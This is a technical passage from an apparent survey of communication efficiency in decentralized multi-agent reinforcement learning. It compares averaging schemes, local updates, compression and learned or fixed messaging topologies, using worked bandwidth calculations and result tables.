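Bandwidth can be a tighter limit than energy. Suppose a hundred agents on a ring each have a critic with 100,000 parameters of four bytes. One copy is 400 kB and takes 3.2 seconds to send at 1 Mbit/s. Reducing disagreement a hundredfold takes about 3,500 rounds of plain averaging, because the ring has a small spectral gap. Each agent therefore sends 1.4 GB, which takes 3.1 hours. If agents with a common neighbour can't transmit at the same time, each round needs at least three slots and the total exceeds nine hours.

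The agents could instead average their critics' parameters along a *tree*, a set of links with exactly one route between any two agents. Removing one link from the ring leaves a path, which is a tree, and an agent near the middle can serve as its root. Starting from the ends, each agent adds its own parameters to the sum it receives and passes the result towards the root. The root divides the total by 100 and sends the average back. This takes 99 transmissions in each direction, one per link.

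| Method on the ring | Transmissions | Data sent per agent | Time without interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 350,000 | 1.4 GB | 3.1 hours |
| Accelerated averaging | about 10,000 | 40 MB | 5 minutes |
| Summing along a tree | 198 | at most 0.8 MB | 5 minutes |

One broadcast reaches both neighbours on the ring, so 350,000 transmissions deliver 700,000 messages. The tree also gives the exact average. A small spectral gap slows averaging but not the tree, whose speed depends only on its depth, so a sparse graph can favour using a centre. Accelerated averaging is as fast as the tree here but needs fifty times as many transmissions.

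This comparison assumes that the routes keep working. If a link next to the root fails, about half the team's data is missing until the agents find a new route, and if the root itself fails, they need a new root. Averaging needs no routes and gives no agent a special role. Every agent has a usable estimate throughout, and averaging can tolerate intermittent links as long as they connect the team over time and don't give more weight to some agents' rewards.

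Another limitation is that the tree saves transmissions only when agents need a sum. A centralised critic needs everyone's observations and actions, which agents can't add together on the way. Forwarding a separate record from each agent to the middle of the path takes 2,500 transmissions, and the agents beside the centre each relay about half the team's data. Barbarossa and colleagues also warn of the damage an attack on a central collection point could do.

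Agents that know their own positions can average their values with fewer transmissions. According to Dimakis, Sarwate and Wainwright (2007), in *Geographic Gossip*, ordinary gossip on a random network wastes energy by circulating the same information repeatedly. It needs about n² transmissions, up to logarithmic factors, roughly as many as if every agent sent its value to every other. In their method, an agent picks a random point in the square, neighbours relay its value towards that point, and it averages with the agent they reach there. Each exchange takes more hops, but the team needs far fewer exchanges. This reduces the number of transmissions by a factor of √(n/log n), or about 5 for a hundred agents and 33 for ten thousand, ignoring constants. Bénézit, Dimakis and colleagues (2008), in *Order-Optimal Consensus through Randomized Path Averaging*, also average the values of all the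 agents along the route, which reduces the number of transmissions to order n, as with a tree.

Learning methods rarely need close agreement at every update, and many take only one consensus step. But with time slots, even one round on this ring takes about ten seconds, and a robot that acts ten times a second takes about a hundred actions in that time. The team therefore has to send fewer messages, smaller messages, or both.

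### Sending less while learning

The simplest way to reduce communication is to make several critic updates between messages, but each critic can then drift towards its own agent's rewards. On the three-signal line, a constant difference e between A's error and the average kept A's copy 2βe above the team average. With K updates per message, the offset grows to about 2βKe, so the agents need a smaller step size β.

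*Sample and Communication Efficient Fully Decentralized MARL Policy Evaluation* (Hairi, Zhang and Liu, 2024) analyses this trade-off for linear critics that evaluate a fixed policy. It compares making several local updates between messages with exchanging messages after every sample, and with batching, in which agents average the updates from many samples before changing their critics once. The table uses the paper's rates for a squared error of ε = 0.01, with all constants set to one.

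| Method | Samples | Communication rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A message after every sample | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Batching | 4,600 | 46 |
| Several local updates per message | 2,100 | 46 |

Samples also take time in the field. For traffic signals with ten-second steps, 2,100 samples take six hours and 4,600 take thirteen.

In a simulated test with 20 agents on a ring, local updates and batching both converged within 200 rounds at 50 samples per message. The method that sent a message after every sample had not converged after 400 rounds. With 200 or more local updates per message, learning was faster at first but ended with a larger, less stable error. In a landmark task with nine agents, local updates needed about 250 rounds, compared with more than 500 for the other two methods.

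The theorem doesn't cover the ring experiment, because it requires βK to be at most about η^(N−1)/4, where η is the smallest non-zero averaging weight. With η = 0.3 and 20 agents, that limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, but the experiment used β = 0.005 and K = 50, so βK was 0.25. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the theorem for using local updates on a ring, but they don't show how much communication a team saves while its policies are changing.

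*Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (Xiong and Singh, 2026) addresses the problem of changing policies. Between messages, agents can reuse old data by weighting it, as HAPPO does, by the product of the other agents' probability ratios. If each of 99 other agents has become 5% more likely to take its recorded action, the weight is 1.05⁹⁹, or about 125, and a few samples can dominate the gradient estimate. If each has become only 1% more likely to do so, the weight is about 2.7.

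Xiong and Singh keep the ratios close to one by collecting data for policies the agents haven't reached yet. At each communication round, the agents use their current gradient to predict their next several policies, try them all, and share the results. Later updates use the data from the closest prediction. In one-step games where all agents' incentives follow a common function, the method needs about ε^(−3/4) communication rounds and ε^(−11/4) samples. Ignoring constants and the number of actions, that is about 32 rounds and 316,000 samples at ε = 0.01, compared with a million of each for an earlier method.

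The method guarantees that every agent's Nash gap is at most ε, but two agents stuck on the worse of two joint choices also meet that condition. It also assumes a shared data store that every agent can read at each communication round, which suits a team with occasional access to a server better than one with only neighbour-to-neighbour radio. Each round carries the data for all the predicted policies, so fewer rounds may not mean fewer bytes. Xiong and Singh report that adding the prediction step to MAPPO preserved performance at communication intervals where the standard algorithm failed.

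*Compression* makes each message smaller. An agent might send only the largest 1% of the entries in its update. With *error feedback*, it keeps what it left out and adds it to the next update. For example, if the update is (10, 3, 1) and the agent sends only the 10, it keeps (0, 3, 1). If the next update is also (0, 3, 1), the total is (0, 6, 2) and it sends the 6. For the critic with 100,000 parameters, sending the 1,000 largest entries and their positions takes about 8 kB instead of 400 kB.

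Alghunaim and Yuan (2026), in *CED-EF*, proved that a method of this kind eventually learns as fast as one without compression. Their result is for agents that have independent data and look for common parameters, not for a team in one environment. Their bound on the initial period before the full speed-up from having N agents grows as N³/(δ⁴ × gap⁴), where δ is the share of a message's squared length that compression is sure to preserve. Keeping the largest 1% of entries guarantees only δ = 0.01, which multiplies the bound by 10⁸, or by 10⁴ under an extra condition that makes the objective easier to optimise. In the worst case, when all entries have the same size, compression could therefore increase the number of rounds by a much larger factor than it reduces the data per round. Compression loses much less if a few entries make up most of the update.

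Very small messages can waste bandwidth. Lin and colleagues' method sends one parameter at a time, in a message of two numbers, or eight bytes. If every packet also carries 40 bytes of addresses and other overhead, sending each of the 100,000 parameters once takes 4.8 MB, twelve times the size of the critic. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* averages only rewards and sends no parameters. With the same overhead, a packet with one reward takes 44 bytes, about a nine-thousandth of the critic's size.

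Agents can also stay silent when they have little new to report. In *Event-Based Communication in Multi-Agent Distributed Q-Learning* (Jarne Ornia and Mazo, 2021), agents explore the same problem and send their experiences to a central learner only when necessary. Jarne Ornia and Mazo report that this substantially reduces data transmission during training, and they analyse which of ordinary Q-learning's convergence guarantees remain. The method still depends on the central learner.

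### Sending less while acting

Most research on learned communication tries to reduce the number of messages sent during execution, and much of it trains the agents centrally. *Event-triggered* policies, for example, send a message only when a learned rule calls for one. *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020) first trains the policies with every message sent, so this stage saves no messages. It then freezes the policies and trains a gate that compares each agent's new message with the last one it sent. The gate learns to do more than detect change, since agents sometimes sent a message when their observations had hardly changed.

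*Toward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Event-Triggered Control* (2023) describes how agents penalised for sending messages from the start of training quickly stop communicating, before they have learned to use what they receive, and then can't learn to cooperate. Its remedy is an entropy bonus that delays learning when to communicate until the agents have explored. Rewards still typically fall as the agents send fewer messages.

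Choosing recipients is hard in a large team. Each of the N(N − 1) possible directed links among N agents can be on or off, so ten agents have about 10²⁷ possible graphs at every step. In *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026), agents learn to sort themselves into loose groups, which stay fixed for several steps and make messages within a group more likely. At each step an agent chooses whether to send a message and, if so, to which single agent, so the team sends at most N messages per step. A central critic estimates whether a message was useful by comparing the recipient's predicted value with and without it, much as COMA does for actions. Vora and colleagues report that the method still works with hundreds of agents, while earlier learned-communication methods get worse as the team grows. The groups and the critic exist only during training, which uses the global state.

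*Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ExpoComm, which chooses each agent's recipients by a fixed rule instead of learning them. The agents are arranged in an arbitrary order and linked by an exponential graph. In a team of 100, each agent sends one message per step, first to the agent one place ahead, then two, then four, and so on up to 64. This takes 100 messages per step instead of the 9,900 needed for every agent to contact every other, and information can still reach the whole team within seven steps. Each agent has a memory that accumulates the information it receives, and an extra training task makes its messages reflect the global state. In a denser version, each agent sends messages to the agents at all seven distances at every step.

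Li and colleagues tested both versions on simulated maintenance planning, using QMIX for training. The scores are percentages relative to expert rules, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. In the random-graph version, each agent receives messages from one other agent, chosen at random.

| Task | Agents | No messages | Random graph | ExpoComm, one recipient | ExpoComm, all distances |
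|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent wear | 50 | 26.4 (3.4) | 24.9 (3.8) | 27.3 (2.3) | 28.3 (2.5) |
| Correlated wear | 50 | 24.8 (4.2) | 34.6 (9.7) | 43.8 (6.3) | 40.0 (3.2) |
| Offshore wind farm | 50 | 62.5 (3.5) | 63.0 (3.0) | 64.7 (0.3) | 65.2 (0.5) |
| Independent wear | 100 | 12.9 (6.9) | 21.9 (6.0) | 27.3 (13.3) | 27.8 (5.7) |
| Correlated wear | 100 | −40.2 (96.4) | −65.1 (65.1) | 19.2 (23.9) | 17.3 (22.7) |
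| Offshore wind farm | 100 | 65.6 (0.5) | 66.7 (0.5) | 65.3 (1.3) | 66.2 (0.4) |

Messages gave the clearest gain for 50 agents with correlated wear, where an agent can infer something about other components from the condition of one. They made little difference in the wind farm. Sending about seven times as many messages had no consistent advantage over sending to a single recipient, which is useful for teams with little bandwidth.

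However, Li and colleagues treat every message as equally demanding, whereas a radio message needs more energy to travel farther. Two random points in a square kilometre are about 520 metres apart on average. At α = 4, sending a message that far takes about 120 times as much radiated energy as sending it 156 metres, the range needed to connect a hundred agents. Relaying the message over short links takes at least four transmissions and adds delay. An exponential graph therefore suits agents on a wired network better than robots spread across a field.

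### Simulated savings and real radios

Most of the savings above are in rounds or messages, not measured energy. Hairi and colleagues counted rounds in simulated tasks, Li and colleagues set the number of recipients per simulated step, and Barbarossa and colleagues calculated energy from a formula. Yang and Liu's results on power dispatch and Shaik and colleagues' results on StarCraft and robot control also came from simulations. None of these experiments shows how long a battery would last or how much a real radio channel would slow learning.

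*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a review of 29 publications, describes imperfect communication as important but less studied. Its example is a method that uses memory to combine messages arriving after a fixed delay, whereas delays on a busy radio channel vary with traffic. The review calls for methods that still work under realistic communication conditions and for standard benchmarks of system-level performance.

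Devices in the random-access network learn when to transmit so that their data packets don't collide. If their training messages use the same channel, those messages can also collide with the data, so a fair test would have to count the throughput lost while the devices learn.
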